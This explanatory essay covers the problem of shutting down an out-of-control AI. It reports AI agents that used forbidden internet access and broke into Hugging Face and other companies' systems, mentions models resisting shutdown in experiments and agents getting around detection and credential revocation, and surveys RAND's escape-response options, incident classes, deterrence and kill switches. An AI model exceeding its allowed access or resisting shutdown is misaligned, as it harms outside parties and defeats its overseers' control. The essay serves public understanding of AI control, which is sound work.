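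The July attack on Hugging Face also ended with an ordinary shutdown, but only after a long delay, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the internet when it should have had no access, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know how much this mattered. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal service, which security staff rebuilt before the tests resumed. The agents were online again by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. Hugging Face's security team eventually stopped them on its side. OpenAI started shutting down the test runs after an alert on 19 July.

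The models were running on OpenAI's computers, so the company could stop them by ending the tests. OpenAI (2026) says it then deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and cut off researchers' access to it. Almost eight weeks had passed since a model first gained forbidden internet access. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company wants the most serious cases to eventually trigger a shutdown with no human involved.

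Anthropic then checked its own tests. The office of Ted Lieu, a US congressman who wants a kill-switch law, says the company found three cases since April in which Claude models entered outside companies' systems without permission, after a vendor wrongly gave the models internet access.

Ending the tests was enough to stop OpenAI's models. But some models have resisted shutdown in experiments, which raises the question of what people could do if ending a test didn't stop a model.

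### RAND's three options for an AI that has spread

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) assumes an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, is about to cause a catastrophe, and can keep running without human maintainers. He considers only options that might work worldwide and that the United States could carry out alone and quickly. He took up the subject because, as he told Joshua Keating of Vox in *How to kill a rogue AI*, "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

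**A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse** is the most violent of the three. The United States would explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, each producing a pulse that causes a sudden voltage in wires and circuits. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, which could ruin small electronics. A slower part of the pulse could do catastrophic damage to the power grid.

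It is much less clear that the pulse would stop an AI. Data centres are indoors, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces the field to a tenth of its strength. Vermeer thinks the only way to know how much equipment would fail is to set off a real pulse. *How to kill a rogue AI* recounts that the United States did so in 1962, when it exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb 250 miles above the Pacific, but that was long before modern data centres.

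The number of warheads is another problem. A single explosion would produce more than three-quarters of the peak field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. By the same arithmetic, covering all of the world's land would take about 1,500. The explosions would also have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover, while other nuclear powers watched what looked like a first strike and decided whether to retaliate.

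Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If the AI had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups, people would have crippled their own power and communications just when they needed them. He adds that if authorities knew where the AI was, they would probably do better to cut power to a group of data centres or a region.

**A global internet shutdown** would leave the AI intact but could stop it from spreading further and prevent its copies from working together. Vermeer looks at three ways to do it:

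- The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that data takes through their networks. This would make nearly all of the internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and almost all of them would have to act at once.
- The organisations that run the domain name system, the internet's address book, could shut down its 13 root servers. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States, so Vermeer thinks this may be easier. But many other computers keep copies of the address book, and most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI could also do without names and use numerical addresses.
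- People could physically disconnect the network. There are more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but data could still travel over satellites and private networks. Vermeer considers a complete disconnection physically impossible in the time available.

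Any of these methods would do serious harm if it worked, because banks, traffic control, emergency services and the control systems of essential industries all use the internet. People would then have to find and remove the AI without the internet to coordinate the work. Vermeer thinks the first two methods might be feasible for a while, but a capable AI could find ways around them. The address-book method could easily leave people cut off while the AI kept running.

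**Specialised AI** would do the least damage to infrastructure. Vermeer describes two kinds, both hypothetical. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up processing power the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would track down the rogue AI and delete it from each machine.

The hunter/killer would have one advantage, because people could give it whole data centres to run on while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. But to win, it might need as much independence as the AI it was fighting, and its makers could then lose control of it too. Vermeer thinks specialised AI is more likely to work than the other two options, though he calls the approach highly speculative.

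He suggests combining the methods, for example by using specialised AI first, then restricting the internet, and using the pulse only if everything else fails, but he doubts that existing tools would be enough. He wants governments to plan together before a crisis, and concludes that without effective tools "it will be imperative that we never encounter such a crisis".

Vermeer deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so the paper has little bearing on ordinary unplugging. Its worst case also assumes an AI that can survive without people to maintain its hardware, which today's AI cannot do. The paper is a much better argument against relying on governments to shut down an AI with larger-scale measures if local ones failed.

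### "Extremely costly" or "impossible"

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which people have lost control of an AI when it operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, who also reviewed Vermeer's paper, treats the costly and impossible cases as separate problems. If regaining control would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for doing it. If it would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only remedy is to change conditions beforehand so that regaining control would be possible, though still very costly, for example by making sure that people can physically shut down every large power plant and that no cyberattack can override them.

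For the extremely costly cases, Gruetzemacher sorts the possible responses into three classes:

- **Class 0** affects no more than a single facility.
- **Class 1** restricts important infrastructure, for instance by shutting down parts of the internet or groups of data centres.
- **Class 2** shuts down essential infrastructure on a wide scale, including electricity and factories, and would probably harm billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care.

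As a rule, the danger should be at least roughly as great as the harm the response would do.

By this scheme, Operation Dark Storm is a Class 2 response, and a more extreme one than Gruetzemacher describes. People can restart a power grid, but the humans in *The Second Renaissance* had no way to restore sunlight. They acted as though they could regain control by accepting enormous damage, when it was probably already impossible. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI needs to operate on a global scale: data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. Zero One controlled its own supply of nearly all of them.

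The plan may also have been disproportionate, because it put most of humanity at risk of starvation to avoid defeat by machines that had earlier asked to join the United Nations. The humans could reply that they were losing a war and had no reason to expect mercy, and what the machines did to them afterwards supports that.

The distinction is weak because people may not know which kind of case they are in until they have tried to regain control. Gruetzemacher would allow a Class 2 response only with very high confidence about the threat, but admits that such confidence may be hard to get quickly. The distinction is therefore more useful for deciding what to build in advance than what to do in a crisis.

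People would also have to remove the AI before restoring the power or the network, or it could start acting again. Gruetzemacher says the surest solution is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the affected computers and networks, but doubts that anyone would do either unless the damage were already close to existential.

### Threatening another country's AI

Governments might also attack an AI project before it produces anything dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks heads the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

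Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a standoff in which no country tries to dominate the world with AI because each expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Rivals would act because a country trying this might lose control of the AI, or might keep control and become impossible to resist. They could begin with spying and secret sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, then to physical attacks on those sites, and finally to threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that physical attacks are probably unnecessary and that countries are already in this standoff, whether they like it or not.

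"Superintelligence Strategy" advises building large data centres in remote places, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would not endanger a city. That would protect people from explosions, but it would do little to protect them from losing power if the attacker hit a power plant that also supplied a town. A remote data centre with its own power plant would avoid that problem, but it would also be harder to shut down by cutting off the grid.

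Hendrycks and colleagues also want inspections, so that countries can tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only runs consumer services. Without inspections, a government might bomb the wrong one. Deterrence works on the governments that build AI, so it offers little help once an AI has escaped and copied itself. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead proposes that the United States make itself and its AI industry more resilient, without trying to limit how fast anyone develops AI.

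### How the options compare with the scorched sky

| | What people cut | Who else depends on it | What the AI could use instead | Whether people could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation Dark Storm | Sunlight | Everyone, for food | Human bodies and fusion | No, the sky stays dark |
| Operator's shutdown | One system | Its users | Copies elsewhere, if any exist | Yes, by restarting it |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Electronics and the grid | Almost everyone in the area | Shielded machines and backups | Only by replacing equipment |
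| Internet shutdown | Connections between computers | Almost everyone | Private networks and satellites | Mostly, but slowly if people cut cables |
| Specialised AI | The rogue AI's use of computers | The computers' owners | Machines it can defend | Only if people keep control of the new AI |
| Class 2 shutdown | Electricity and factories | Billions of people | Backup power | Power can return, but many people may have died |
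| Attack on a rival's AI project | Data centres or their power | Their users, and sometimes nearby towns | Other data centres | Usually, by rebuilding |

The electromagnetic pulse is the closest match to Dark Storm. In both cases, people use the sky to attack machines on the ground, badly harm themselves, and find out only afterwards whether it worked. The pulse has the advantage that it could damage computers directly, while Dark Storm only took away one source of energy.

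Being able to undo a shutdown is less of an advantage than it seems, because reconnecting the network could also reconnect the AI. Dark Storm avoided this problem only because it was permanent.

### The state of the off switch in late 2026

In the United States, a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced AI to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. It had support from both parties but was still in committee in mid-September, according to Hall. The Hugging Face attack suggests that such a law would be useful but not enough, since OpenAI could already stop its models.

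Colgan and colleagues list six steps for stopping an out-of-control AI, and cutting the electricity is the last. The first two are noticing the problem and revoking the AI's credentials, and the researchers report signs that agents in tests can already get around both. Axios reported that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, only some of which the company had fixed by September.

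Vermeer told Hall that even where a kill switch is trivial to build, the "incentives are just not aligned to use" it, because a company that shuts down its system loses business to competitors. Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggests making each data-centre chip stop unless it receives a message from the authorities every minute. Nobody would then need to reach the AI's power supply to shut it down.

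This would work only on chips that had the feature, and only if an AI couldn't forge the message. A fault in the signal could also stop every system that relied on it. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, warns that using a kill switch could disrupt work around the world and advises organisations to plan for losing their AI.
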